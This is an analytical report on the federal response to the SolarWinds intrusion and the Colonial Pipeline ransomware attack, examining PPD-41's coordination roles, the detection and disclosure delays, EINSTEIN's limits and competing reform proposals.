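# SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline as tests of US cyber crisis coordination

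## The two incidents and the federal system that met them

In December 2020 federal agencies learned that Russian intelligence officers had been inside some of their computer networks for months. The intruders had come in through Orion, a network-monitoring product that the agencies bought from the Texas company SolarWinds. In May 2021 a criminal group locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline and demanded a ransom, and the company shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States. Both incidents fell under Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), which President Barack Obama issued in July 2016 to settle which federal agency does what after a cyber incident.

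The federal government was a victim of the SolarWinds breach, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that protects civilian federal networks, could issue binding orders to other civilian agencies. Colonial, by contrast, is a private company, and its own employees decided to stop the pipeline.

### Orion and the SolarWinds intrusion

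Organizations use Orion to monitor their networks and manage the devices connected to them. To run hundreds of machines from one screen, an administrator has to give Orion access to them, often with privileged passwords, so whoever controls Orion gains much of the same access. Federal agencies used it widely.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, reconstructed the intrusion in *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). The attackers entered SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, a date GAO attributes to the company's chief executive. They first tried out test code in Orion. In February 2020 they began adding malicious code to a file that SolarWinds unknowingly shipped to customers in genuine updates.

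The hidden file lay dormant for about two weeks after a customer installed it. It then gathered information about the system and, on some networks, connected to servers under the attackers' control. The attackers reviewed the information and chose which networks to exploit further. They sent more malware into those networks through the same opening and tried to secure long-term access through legitimate accounts. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a compromised update, but that the attackers went on to compromise fewer than 100. A National Security Council official said the attackers had breached nine federal agencies. Their main purpose was espionage, though GAO noted that the same access would have allowed far more destructive operations.

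A private security firm found the SolarWinds campaign, which had gone undetected by EINSTEIN, the federal sensor system that monitors traffic between civilian agencies and the internet for known signs of attack.

| Date | SolarWinds: event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 | Earliest known entry into SolarWinds' network |
| February 2020 | Attackers begin adding malicious code to an Orion file |
| Late March to early June 2020 | Customers can download the compromised updates |
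| November 2020 | A private security firm finds evidence of the campaign |
| December 13, 2020 | CISA issues Emergency Directive 21-01 to civilian agencies |
| December 16, 2020 | CISA, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announce a joint coordination group |
| December 17, 2020 | CISA publishes a technical alert, and the National Security Agency (NSA) an advisory |
| January 5, 2021 | The group's agencies state that the attacker is likely Russian |
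| April 15, 2021 | CISA, the FBI and the NSA name the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service |
| By April 19, 2021 | The coordination group dissolves |
| May 14, 2021 | CISA publishes full instructions for evicting the attackers |

The response dates come mostly from an appendix that GAO compiled from the agencies' own documents. They are reliable for directives, alerts and joint statements, which are public and dated, but the appendix does not record private warnings or telephone calls. Its first entry is the emergency directive of December 13, and it does not show which officials already knew of the breach by then.

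### Colonial Pipeline and the ransomware attack

Colonial moves gasoline, diesel, aviation fuel and home heating oil from 29 refineries on the Gulf Coast as far as New York Harbor. It owns neither the refineries nor the fuel. According to the chief executive's 2021 *Testimony of Joseph Blount*, the system is more than 5,500 miles long, can carry more than 100 million gallons a day and supplies nearly half of the fuel the East Coast consumes. Airports, ambulance services and motorists depend on it.

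In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key. Blount believed that the attackers, a group calling itself DarkSide, had encrypted Colonial's IT network, the computers it uses for business. A separate operational technology (OT) network controls the pipeline. Colonial halted operations to keep the malware from reaching the OT network, if it had not already done so.

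| Date (Eastern time) | Colonial: event |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2021, just before 5:00 a.m. | An employee finds a ransom note on the IT network; a control-center supervisor then orders operations to stop |
| 5:55 a.m. | Employees begin the shutdown |
| 6:10 a.m. | Employees confirm that the whole pipeline has stopped |
| Same morning | Colonial contacts the FBI and arranges a call, within hours, to brief the FBI and CISA |
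| Within hours | Colonial returns some local lines to manual operation |
| May 12, 2021, evening | Colonial begins returning all its pipelines to service |

Blount gave these times to a Senate committee a month after the attack, while defending his employees' decision and his own choice to pay the ransom. He had a stake in how the response was judged, but the FBI and CISA could have contradicted him about the calls, so that part of his account is safer to rely on than his praise of the company's response.

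The two responses overlapped. On the day Colonial shut down, CISA, the FBI, the NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published another advisory on the Russian service behind SolarWinds. CISA issued its eviction instructions two days after the pipeline restarted.

### Presidential Policy Directive 41

The White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), known as PPD-41, covers any cyber incident, in government or in a private firm. It defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a network that endangers, or is about to endanger, computers, communications systems, the data they hold or the infrastructure they run. The danger may be to secrecy, accuracy or the system's ability to work. The definition can include a weakness that an attacker could exploit, even if nobody has yet done so.

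A significant cyber incident is one "likely to result in demonstrable harm" to national security, the economy, foreign relations, public health and safety, civil liberties or public confidence. Officials may count a group of related incidents together, which matters when an attacker breaks into many organizations by one route and no single breach seems to meet the definition. Because the harm need only be likely, officials can apply the definition before any harm occurs.

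Under the White House's *Annex for Presidential Policy Directive*, a companion to PPD-41, any breach of a federal network that an agency classifies as a "major incident" under federal information-security law automatically counts as a significant cyber incident.

Federal agencies respond to an incident along concurrent lines of effort, and in a significant incident each of the three main lines has a lead agency. The Department of Justice, acting through the FBI and a joint investigative task force, leads threat response, which covers investigating at the victim's site, gathering evidence, identifying the attacker and looking for ways to disrupt the operation. The Department of Homeland Security leads asset response, which means helping victims protect their systems and finding others exposed to the same weakness. CISA did this work in the SolarWinds case. The Office of the Director of National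 Intelligence leads intelligence support. An agency whose own systems are breached is also primarily responsible for managing the effects on its operations, customers and staff. When the victim is a private firm, the government typically leaves this to the firm.

Each sector of critical infrastructure also has a sector-specific agency with expertise in the industry. Under PPD-41, that agency coordinates the government's understanding of how an incident may affect private operators' business and operations. The annex assigns the energy sector to the Department of Energy, and transportation systems jointly to the Departments of Homeland Security and Transportation. A fuel pipeline could plausibly belong to either sector. Blount testified that in Colonial's case the Energy Department became "the lead Federal agency". PPD-41 gives sector agencies no such title. The nearest match is a provision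 in the White House annex for incidents with both cyber and physical effects, under which the cyber responders combine with the lead agency managing the physical consequences.

Federal responders are to safeguard the details of the incident and sensitive private information, and they "generally will defer to affected entities" in notifying other affected firms and the public. If a public statement would serve a significant federal interest, officials coordinate their approach with the victim as far as possible. The victim therefore has a good deal of influence over when its customers and competitors learn of the incident. Within the government, however, the first federal agency to become aware of an incident must rapidly notify the other relevant agencies, though the directive doesn't specify a number of hours.

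It also grants no new powers. A closing clause provides that nothing in it "alters, supersedes, or limits the authorities of Federal agencies". CISA's emergency directives bind civilian agencies because of other law, and a regulator that had no authority over a pipeline company before an incident does not gain any afterward. When an incident hits several agencies, each still decides when to restart its own systems, after a written recommendation from the White House budget office and the lead agencies. The Secretary of Defense manages the response on military networks, and the Director of National Intelligence manages it on intelligence networks.

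### The Cyber Unified Coordination Group

Under the directive, agencies coordinate mainly through a Cyber Unified Coordination Group (UCG), a temporary interagency body formed for a significant incident. It normally consists of the three lead agencies, plus the sector agency if the incident affects or is likely to affect its industry. States, foreign counterparts and private firms may join. Members are to share information, plan response and recovery tasks together, and keep communications to victims and the public consistent.

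Agencies can come to form a UCG by any of three routes:

- The National Security Council's Principals Committee (Cabinet-level officials) or Deputies Committee can direct it, as can the Cyber Response Group, a standing White House committee of senior officials from the departments with cyber duties.
- Two or more agencies that generally take part in the Cyber Response Group can request it.
- It is obligatory when a significant cyber incident affects a critical infrastructure operator on a particular list. The Secretary of Homeland Security puts operators on it if a cyber incident at one of them could reasonably lead to catastrophe, for a region or the whole country, in public health or safety, the economy or national security.

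The directive uses "shall" for all three, but a group must be formed without anyone asking only when the incident affects an operator on the list. Even then, the incident must first be judged significant, and the Secretary must already have put the operator on the list. The directive sets no deadline for forming a group.

A UCG cannot command its members. Agencies keep operational control of their own people and equipment unless their heads agree otherwise. Disagreements go to the Cyber Response Group and, if necessary, to the deputies. The UCG dissolves when the incident no longer needs enhanced coordination or no longer needs more than one agency's resources. The chair of the Cyber Response Group must then order a review, with a report due within 30 days.

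### The 2016 response plan and its severity scale

The annex gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to submit a national plan. The result was the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2016), now published by CISA. The plan describes itself as a strategic framework and "not a tactical or operational plan". It sets out who has which role, and agencies and companies are to use it to write their own procedures. Its most practical element is a common scale for rating incidents.

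| Level | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential event |
| 1, low | Unlikely to affect public health or safety, national or economic security, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence |
| 2, medium | May affect them |
| 3, high | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on them |
| 4, severe | Likely to have a significant impact on public health or safety, national or economic security, foreign relations or civil liberties |
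| 5, emergency | Imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, national government security or lives |

An incident at level 3 or above is a significant cyber incident. PPD-41's coordination arrangements for such incidents therefore apply only if officials judge that harm is "likely", not merely that it "may" occur. They have to make this judgment early, when they know least about how far an attacker has gone. Three federal cyber centers, one for each main line of effort, make the assessment jointly and may consult the industry concerned.

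According to the CISA plan, the government may well learn of a significant incident through voluntary reports from the victim or its sector, because private companies own most critical infrastructure. Private membership of a UCG is also voluntary. The plan is inconsistent about whether a UCG must be formed. In one passage the government "may" form one after a significant incident, while in another a UCG "will" be formed under the three routes. An official who wanted to avoid convening a group could cite the first passage as some justification, although a presidential directive outranks a departmental plan.

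The December 2016 National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP) was in force during both incidents, and CISA's *NCIRP Background* page still lists it as the current edition. CISA released a draft revision for public comment in December 2024 (*National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update*, 2024), and the comment period has since closed. The staff behind the plan are also changing. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reported that on November 25, 2026, the White House announced it would reorganize its cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. The White House also promised more than 400 additional hires at CISA, which had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, according to figures from a congressional hearing six days earlier.

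### Three lags

PPD-41 sets no deadlines of its own, so judging the speed of the response requires an outside measure. It helps to split the delay into three parts, because different people are responsible for each.

Detection lag is the time from the start of an incident until anyone notices it. For SolarWinds, it was about 22 months from the first entry into the company's network, or between seven and eight months from late March 2020, when customers could first download a compromised update. The shorter figure is fairer for federal defenders, who had no compromised Orion update to find before then. Colonial learned of its attack from a note the attackers left. Blount believed that they had used an old remote-access profile that should no longer have been active, but he gave no date for their entry, so the lag can't be calculated from his testimony.

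Disclosure lag is the time between a private firm noticing an incident and the government learning of it. Colonial's was hours at most. For SolarWinds, GAO dates the security firm's discovery to November 2020 and its public announcement to December, so the lag can only be narrowed to days or weeks.

Coordination lag runs from the government's first knowledge of an incident until agencies act together. PPD-41 exists to shorten this interval, and its start and end dates are the hardest to establish. In the SolarWinds case, CISA issued its emergency directive three days before the UCG was announced. But CISA already knew of the compromise when it issued the directive, and agencies may have been working together before the announcement. For Colonial, the May 7 call with the FBI and CISA is the earliest event that could count as joint action. Listening to the same briefing is a minimal form of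 joint action, though, and the lag is longer if the definition requires shared tasks or a formal group.

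## Four judgments of the federal response

People who have judged the federal response mostly agree on the dates but disagree about which delay did the damage and whether anyone in Washington could have shortened it.

### The system worked once it was alerted

On April 19, 2021, the White House stood down the UCG for SolarWinds and a second group, which had handled a separate wave of break-ins through Microsoft Exchange, an email server product. It cited "the vastly increased patching and reduction in victims" and said ordinary procedures would be enough for the rest.

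The White House statement bases its case on what the agencies achieved in those months. The FBI and the Department of Justice used their legal powers and industry contacts to narrow the possible SolarWinds victims outside government from a worst case of 16,800 organizations to fewer than 100 that the attackers had targeted and exploited. Investigators could then concentrate on those victims and work out what the attackers were after. The NSA and CISA published the attackers' techniques and ways to block them. The Exchange group brought companies into its work and obtained a one-click tool for patching and clean-up from Microsoft. The White House offered these as lessons for future incidents, so it was partly claiming that the government had learned from one crisis to the next.

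Officials from three of the four agencies in the groups also told GAO that a central forum had improved coordination. Members met daily at first, then a few times a week as the need fell. An FBI official said this contact let the bureau work quickly with other agencies and get joint technical advisories to victims.

These officials were judging their own work, but some outsiders agreed with them. At the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the NSA's December advisory had done the world "a great service". George Kurtz, who runs CrowdStrike, the security firm SolarWinds hired, praised the information and scripts CISA released. Kevin Mandia, chief executive of FireEye, which discovered the campaign, testified that "nobody was surprised" when he briefed the government. He thought officials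 had sensed odd behavior on certain networks without finding the cause, and that FireEye's discovery "connected a lot of dots".

The best evidence on the Colonial response comes from industry. The New York Cyber Task Force's *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2023), a Columbia University report, draws on talks with nearly forty people, most of them outside government. Many of them thought the federal response was timely and praised the FBI's cooperation with private lawyers. By June 2021, the Justice Department had recovered about $2.3 million of the ransom, which was worth roughly $4.4 million when Colonial paid it.

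Defenders of the response admit faults. Officials from two agencies told GAO that restrictions slowed information sharing, partly because law enforcement, intelligence agencies and companies worked at different levels of classification. Eight of the 12 agencies that shared their lessons with GAO said gaps in their network records had slowed their response. But these are faults in tools and rules, and the remedies in President Joe Biden's executive order of May 2021, such as standards for keeping records and fewer contractual limits on sharing, leave PPD-41's division of roles in place.

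### Nobody was in charge

On February 9, 2021, eight weeks after the UCG was formed, the Democratic chairman and Republican vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee sent a letter to the heads of the group's four agencies. Warner and Rubio (2021) wrote that the briefings they had received conveyed "a disjointed and disorganized response", and urged the agencies to "name and empower a clear leader".

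The senators objected to the structure more than to the people. They argued that if each agency keeps to its own role, tasks that are central to none of them "are likely to fall through the cracks". They wanted a leader with the authority to set priorities and send resources where the response needed them. Because PPD-41 leaves each agency in command of its own staff, they asked the four agencies to use the directive's exception for transfers by mutual agreement. The letter gives no example of a dropped task.

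A day later the administration confirmed that Anne Neuberger, its deputy national security advisor for cyber and emerging technology, would lead the response. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *SSCI Chair & Vice Chair Statement on Anne Neuberger* (2021) called this "welcome news" and repeated that the response had lacked leadership until then.

*Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland?* (Ihme, Boling and colleagues, 2025), an article in the Army War College's journal, makes a fuller version of the argument. Its model is how the government handles other emergencies. The Federal Emergency Management Agency leads after most disasters and the FBI leads federal criminal investigations, and in each case one agency manages the work of the others from planning to the end. PPD-41 instead divides cyber response among three lead agencies and puts none of them in charge of the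 whole response.

In the SolarWinds case, they argue, the consequences were worst after the initial surge. Nobody named an overall lead in December 2020, and when the UCG dissolved in April 2021, no agency remained to coordinate the unfinished work or check that others complied with the law. A month later, most agencies had still not filed required reports on the effects of the breach. Congress had created the Office of the National Cyber Director to advise the president on cyber policy, but the director's post was vacant during both incidents.

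Ihme and colleagues are more troubled by the response to Colonial Pipeline than by the response to SolarWinds. They write that officials never classed the attack as significant and that no Unified Coordination Group formed. The Energy Department took the lead, although Homeland Security was already responsible for pipelines' physical security through the Transportation Security Administration and for their cybersecurity through CISA. Ihme and colleagues suspect that the White House focused on the fuel supply because it thought Mandiant, FireEye's incident-response business, which Colonial had hired, was taking care of the company's computers. They object that this put the effects of the attack ahead of its cause. Members of Congress questioned the Energy Department's lead role at a House hearing that none of its officials attended.

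Ihme and colleagues see the same failure in 2024, when ransomware stopped Change Healthcare, a medical claims processor, and disrupted payments and prescriptions nationwide. Again officials did not treat the attack as significant. The researchers therefore want a permanent lead agency for cyber incidents, whose role would not depend on an incident's classification or on who learned of it first. They would also use the Pentagon and the National Guard, which neither the SolarWinds nor the Colonial Pipeline response drew on, and hold regular joint exercises.

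They overstate one point when they write that every significant incident requires a UCG. PPD-41 requires the group only when the incident also affects an operator on the Homeland Security list. If anything, this helps their argument, because they may underestimate officials' freedom to go without a group.

Company executives had a narrower complaint. SolarWinds' chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, told the senators that dealing with multiple agencies had slowed his company down, and he asked for a single agency that would pass information to the rest. One of the task force's interviewees wanted the government to speak "in one voice, not fifteen". The government could do both without giving anyone power to direct another agency's staff.

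### The government knew only what firms chose to tell it

Two weeks after his letter, Warner raised a different concern as he opened the February hearing. If FireEye had not detected the breach and chosen to come forward, he asked, "would we still be in the dark today?" FireEye had found the intruders in its own network, and Mandia testified that, according to the company's lawyers, it had no legal duty to disclose at the time. Even a federal leader with every power the senators wanted would have had no response to coordinate until FireEye came forward.

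Smith argued for a legal duty to report attacks, which would bind his own company and its customers. He said that government and individual firms each held separate pieces of information about attacks, and nobody could assemble them. He called "some kind of notification obligation" on private companies "the only way we're going to protect the country". He preferred "notification" to "disclosure" because he meant a report to one part of the government, which would pool and use the information. He said the duty should fall at least on technology companies that serve other organizations, and that some protection from lawsuits would make them readier to comply.

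Mandia worried that public reporting would delay warnings to other victims by months. A company may have useful information about an attacker on the first day but need three months to learn what it has lost. If reporting means going public, the company will wait until it can face the legal consequences. He therefore wanted confidential reports of attack methods right away, with legally required notices to affected people afterward. He would place the duty to report on "first responders", meaning anyone who investigates break-ins on behalf of other companies. The definition is narrow, but it covers the firms best placed to notice that several victims have the same attacker.

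The government created some of the obstacles itself. When Microsoft found that attackers had breached a federal agency, its contracts prohibited it from telling any other part of the government. Smith said his staff had to ask each affected agency to pass the news along. The agencies did so quickly, but no central office could count on being told about a breach.

Senator Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, had sought mandatory reporting for years, partly because private firms own 85 percent of the country's critical infrastructure. The bill she wrote with Senator Joe Lieberman reached the Senate floor in 2012 and failed, largely, she said, because a big business group lobbied against it. The FBI later told her that hackers had been inside the group's network while it was lobbying. Senator John Cornyn, a Republican from Texas, also favored a duty to report, perhaps with liability protection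 so that the law would not treat the victim as the offender.

Mandatory reporting gained support after Colonial. In May 2021 the TSA ordered pipeline companies to report cyber incidents within 12 hours of discovery. A broader 2022 law, as the New York Cyber Task Force describes it, required critical infrastructure operators to report attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Colonial had called the FBI on the morning it found the ransom note, so a reporting deadline would have changed little. The government lacked information about the company's defenses before the attack. According to Ihme and colleagues, Colonial had repeatedly rescheduled the TSA's voluntary security reviews.

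### The firms that run the systems should decide

Blount, Colonial's chief executive, defended both the shutdown and the ransom payment in his Senate testimony. The main argument for leaving a shutdown to the company is that its control center staff knew the equipment and stopped the whole line in little more than an hour, while an official in Washington would first have needed a briefing. Colonial also chose Mandiant to repair its computers and declined CISA's technical help, as Ihme and colleagues accept it had every right to do.

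The task force's interviewees gave broader reasons for keeping government in a supporting role. They believed it did best when it kept to work that companies could not do for themselves. One said it should "stop trying to be like a Mandiant" and rely on its strengths. Large firms already buy threat information from security vendors. They wanted the government to provide intelligence they could not get elsewhere, a view across industries, and clear public communication in a crisis. Mandia had similarly told the senators that the government's particular role was to identify attackers and impose consequences on them.

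Another reason was that some in industry doubted the agencies' credibility. During the SolarWinds response, they felt that agencies were telling companies what to do before understanding their own breach. An interviewee recalled a department that assumed it was safe because its network records did not go back far enough to show otherwise.

Others pointed to the security directives the TSA issued after Colonial. An early version required companies to install software patches whenever vendors released them. Patching the systems that run a pipeline can mean taking equipment offline, so compliance could have interrupted the service the rule was meant to protect. The TSA changed the requirement after hearing from industry. Interviewees took this as evidence that the government should consult the people who run the equipment before giving orders.

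Private-sector interviewees also feared that legal requirements would discourage voluntary cooperation. One said companies tell a partner things they would not tell a regulator, and another said of the 2022 reporting law that "the idea of working collaboratively is over". Smith and Mandia, who also spoke for private firms, had asked Congress to require such reporting. Government interviewees replied that finance and defense contracting were among the most heavily regulated industries and also among the most cooperative.

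The task force's own conclusions were more moderate than some of these remarks. It found that Colonial had revealed a need for more federal expertise and more regulatory attention to critical infrastructure. Its private-sector interviewees were mostly from finance, big technology companies, security firms and law, so they could not speak for pipeline operators as authoritatively as Blount.

### Where the judgments part

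Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as whether better sensors would have caught the SolarWinds intruders. If so, the government did not need to depend on FireEye, and a reporting law addresses the smaller problem. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, argued at the Senate Intelligence Committee hearing that agencies could have used ordinary firewall rules to stop the malware from contacting its controllers. Mandia replied that his firm runs more than 600 simulated attacks a year and that no firewall has ever stopped one.

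It is harder to tell whether the UCG sped up the response, because its members' satisfaction with it doesn't show what they would have done without it. Colonial Pipeline allows a rough comparison, since the same agencies responded there without a UCG.

It is also unclear whether anyone should have been able to overrule Colonial. The lead agency that Ihme and colleagues propose would coordinate federal agencies, but it could not command a pipeline company unless Congress gave it that power. The power would be worth having only if officials could have judged the danger to the OT network as well as Colonial did, and soon enough to matter, or if Colonial gave too little weight to the people who needed the fuel.

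Whether the Energy Department was the right choice as lead depends partly on how much the federal fuel measures helped. If waivers and similar steps brought substantial extra fuel to the East Coast before the pipeline restarted, the White House had good reason to concentrate on supply; otherwise, the objection that it neglected the cause of the crisis is stronger.

Finally, it is uncertain how much of this applies to AI. An AI developer might well be the first to see a dangerous failure in its own systems, as FireEye and Colonial were in theirs, which would make reporting and the power to order a shutdown just as contentious. But such a failure might not involve an outside intruder, and much of the expertise that the FBI and CISA brought to these two cases is in finding intruders and shutting them out.

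## Why the SolarWinds intrusion went unseen

SolarWinds' chief executive said intruders were in the company's network for more than a year before their code reached any customer. The attackers then had about seven months in customers' networks before FireEye found them. Federal sensors recorded some of this activity, but no one recognized it. A few organizations had come across parts of the campaign earlier in 2020.

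### From SolarWinds' network to its customers

GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (April 2021) dated the first entry to September 2019, but GAO later dated it to January 2019.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. *Judge Curtails SEC’s Cybersecurity Claims Against SolarWinds*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, summarizes the SEC's account of the early part of the intrusion. According to the SEC, the hackers entered through the company's virtual private network, which staff use to reach office systems remotely. They explored the network and collected data and employees' login credentials.

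By October 2019, according to the trade publication SC Media, the attackers had reached the automated build environment, which turns source code into a finished product, and were testing whether they could insert code there. Code inserted during the build becomes part of the genuine product, so the infected Orion updates would have passed a careful customer's checks that they came from the vendor and that nobody had altered them on the way.

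Because the code lay dormant for two weeks, testing was less likely to catch it. An administrator who tested the update for a few days on a spare machine would have seen Orion behave normally. By the time the hidden file contacted the attackers' servers, staff had less reason to connect the new traffic with an update they had installed two weeks earlier.

In the few networks that the attackers chose to exploit, they used little malware and preferred legitimate credentials and remote access, according to FireEye. In a June letter to Senator Wyden, CISA (2021) described how they abused the systems that manage identity and trust to reach email in Microsoft's cloud. An intruder who signs in as an employee and reads that employee's mail leaves much the same record as the employee would. If the mail is in Microsoft's cloud, the intruder may never need to cross the agency's own internet connection,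 where EINSTEIN's sensors sit.

The detection lag depends heavily on where the count begins.

| Starting point | Event | Time until FireEye's discovery in November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Earliest reported entry to SolarWinds | About 22 months |
| September 2019 | Entry date in GAO's first account | About 14 months |
| October 2019 | Attackers begin testing code in the build system | About 13 months |
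| February 2020 | Attackers begin adding the malicious code | About 9 months |
| Late March 2020 | First infected updates available | 7 to 8 months |
| Mid-April 2020 | Earliest likely contact with the attackers' servers | About 7 months |

The first four rows measure how long SolarWinds failed to notice an intruder in its own systems. Infected copies of Orion probably sent no traffic past federal sensors before mid-April 2020, when the earliest installations would have ended their dormancy. EINSTEIN therefore had about seven months to catch the malware. NPR's account, in WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*, puts the hackers in American networks for nine months, roughly the time from late March to the public announcement in December.

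### What EINSTEIN could recognize

The Department of Homeland Security has defended agency networks with the program behind EINSTEIN since 2003, according to Federal News Network (2023). Reporting on Wyden's questions to CISA, Route Fifty's *CISA lacks insights into agency network defenses* (2021) described EINSTEIN as a $6 billion system. CISA was by then responsible for 101 civilian agencies. The sensors came in three generations, which worked side by side:

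- EINSTEIN 1 keeps records of traffic flows, which show that two addresses exchanged data, and when, without showing what the data contained.
- EINSTEIN 2 compared traffic with signatures, which are patterns that analysts have taken from known attacks, and raised an alert when one matched.
- EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated went a step further and blocked traffic that matched known threats.

When an infected Orion server first contacted the attackers, EINSTEIN 1 would have recorded the connection among an enormous number of others. Nobody had yet linked the destination domain to an attack, so EINSTEIN 2 had no signature for it and EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated had no basis for blocking it. The infected update had arrived as an ordinary download from a trusted supplier, and the server made the connection from inside the agency. CISA told Wyden that no defender, in government or outside it, had network indicators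 for the campaign while it was under way.

Once investigators had identified the attackers' servers, CISA searched its EINSTEIN 1 records for agencies that might have contacted them. EINSTEIN 1, the oldest and simplest generation of the system, proved useful because it recorded every connection, including those that nobody thought suspicious at the time.

Encryption also limited what EINSTEIN could detect. CISA conceded that EINSTEIN 2, built for the technology of a decade earlier, no longer gave it the visibility it needed because more of the traffic entering and leaving federal networks was encrypted. Lawmakers heard the same criticism at a later House hearing, along with the complaint that EINSTEIN detected only traffic already known to be malicious.

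Both weaknesses were already known in 2020. Wyden pointed to a December 2018 GAO report that described CISA's work on detecting malicious traffic that signatures would miss. CISA replied that it had a machine-learning tool for this purpose at two internet providers' sites, as part of EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated. It said that the tool was limited and that commercial products that didn't rely on signatures had also failed to detect the intrusions. It also said it knew of no agency or company whose system for spotting unusual network behavior would have done better. CISA was defending its own program and may have been unaware of a better tool, but the attackers also got into the network of FireEye, a company that sells intrusion detection.

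More sensors of the same kind would therefore have changed little. Even if EINSTEIN had covered every agency connection, it would have let the traffic through unless analysts already knew that the domain was hostile.

If the NSA had learned abroad of the attackers' servers, CISA could have loaded the details into EINSTEIN's sensors, since it draws on classified sources for the system's detection and blocking rules. The NSA has much less freedom to look for such servers at home. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government generally needs an order from a special court before it can conduct electronic surveillance of people inside the United States for intelligence purposes, and the NSA has no general power to monitor private American networks. Foreign spies can therefore rent servers in the United States to run part of an operation where the NSA cannot freely monitor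 it.

These limits only partly explain why the SolarWinds intrusion went undetected. CISA already had lawful access to traffic at the edge of civilian agencies' networks, including the infected servers' communication with the attackers, but didn't recognize that communication as malicious. With wider powers, the NSA would have collected more traffic, much of it belonging to people with no connection to espionage, and its analysts would still have needed a reason to single out one unfamiliar domain. Wider powers would have helped most if the NSA already had a lead from abroad on the attackers and needed to follow it into the United States.

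### FireEye's discovery

According to Mandia, FireEye's first clue to the intrusion was a second phone registered to an employee's login, which the employee had not registered when security staff asked about it. The firm's investigators then traced the intrusion to Orion.

On December 8, 2020, FireEye announced that it had been breached and was working with the FBI, but it had not yet publicly named Orion. A customer told SolarWinds about the malicious code on December 12, according to Mondaq's *Latest Developments In The SolarWinds Case*, a legal commentary. That customer was almost certainly FireEye, since GAO credits the firm with informing SolarWinds. CISA issued its emergency directive on December 13. FireEye said it had notified every affected organization it knew of.

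Private firms found the campaign and warned many of its victims. Microsoft, working with FireEye, found that the attackers had also compromised some of its cloud platforms. It told several federal agencies that intruders had breached their unclassified systems. With other companies, it redirected traffic away from the attackers' domain, which made the malware ineffective by cutting off its main line of communication.

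GAO dates FireEye's discovery of the intruder only to November, so the disclosure lag can only be given as a range. FireEye's December 8 announcement came 8 to 37 days after the discovery, and CISA's December 13 directive came 13 to 42 days after it. These figures are upper limits, since FireEye could have called the FBI privately before it said anything in public. FireEye also spent part of that time working out what had happened, and it could not warn anyone about Orion until it knew that the intruder had come in through Orion.

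FireEye disclosed voluntarily, but a legal deadline like the 72 hours in the 2022 reporting law would have brought disclosure forward by at most five or six weeks, in an intrusion that had already lasted seven months. A duty to report might have mattered more for organizations that had seen something earlier in the year.

### Warnings earlier in 2020

Two SolarWinds customers had already suffered attacks involving Orion. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the SEC alleged Brown knew in 2020 of increasing attacks involving Orion and other company products, including one on a US government agency in May and one on a cybersecurity firm in October. The SEC named neither customer, but *Wired* identified the agency as the Justice Department.

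According to the SEC's *SolarWinds Corporation and Timothy G. Brown*, while investigating an attack on a customer in June 2020, Brown considered whether the attacker meant to use Orion in larger attacks. He called the possibility "very concerning" because "our backends are not that resilient". An internal document that September described the past month's security problems as more than the engineering teams could resolve. A former adviser had also warned the company about its security in 2017, Bloomberg reported soon after the breach became public.

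The SEC selected these passages to support a lawsuit, most of which a judge later dismissed. JD Supra's *Judge dismisses most of SEC’s suit against SolarWinds over cybersecurity disclosures* explains that, in the court's view, SolarWinds did not have to mention the two customers' earlier reports when it told investors about the breach. The ruling concerned what the company owed its shareholders. It leaves open whether SolarWinds should have investigated harder or warned other customers, and it gives no reason to doubt that the company received the two reports.

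If *Wired* is right, the Justice Department had evidence of an attack involving Orion in May 2020, about seven months before CISA's emergency directive. PPD-41 requires an agency to notify other agencies rapidly, even if it does not yet understand the whole campaign. On a strict reading, the government's coordination lag might therefore have been about seven months rather than a few days.

A more forgiving reading is that Justice had found an attack on one department, with its cause still uncertain, and did not yet know that Russian intelligence had corrupted a product used across the government. CISA told Wyden that it became aware of the campaign late in 2020, so even if Justice did pass on its findings in the spring, nobody in government recognized them as part of something larger. Which reading is right depends on what Justice's investigators understood at the time and whom they told.

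Private firms held other evidence. Volexity, a security firm that investigates break-ins, had handled three incidents involving the SolarWinds hackers, according to a16z's *Anatomy of a Hack*, a podcast episode featuring the firm's founder, Steven Adair. Volexity published an analysis of the three cases after the campaign became public. It was well placed to see that one group was behind all three, but it could not see what the Justice Department or SolarWinds had seen.

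SolarWinds had the best chance to connect the attacks, because two of its customers had reported them to the company by October 2020. It also had the most to lose from finding a flaw in its main product. If customers could report such attacks only to the vendor, the government was relying on a company with a commercial reason to hope for a harmless explanation.

### Three rival remedies

The evidence is strongest for outbound blocking. The NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes federal security standards, already advised administrators to block unnecessary traffic. SolarWinds' chief executive told Wyden's office that Orion servers did not need to connect to unknown servers on the internet. CISA agreed that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections would have neutralized the malware, and it had seen firewalls stop the connection attempts in some victims'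 networks, where the attackers went no further. CISA had little to gain from admitting this, which makes its account more persuasive.

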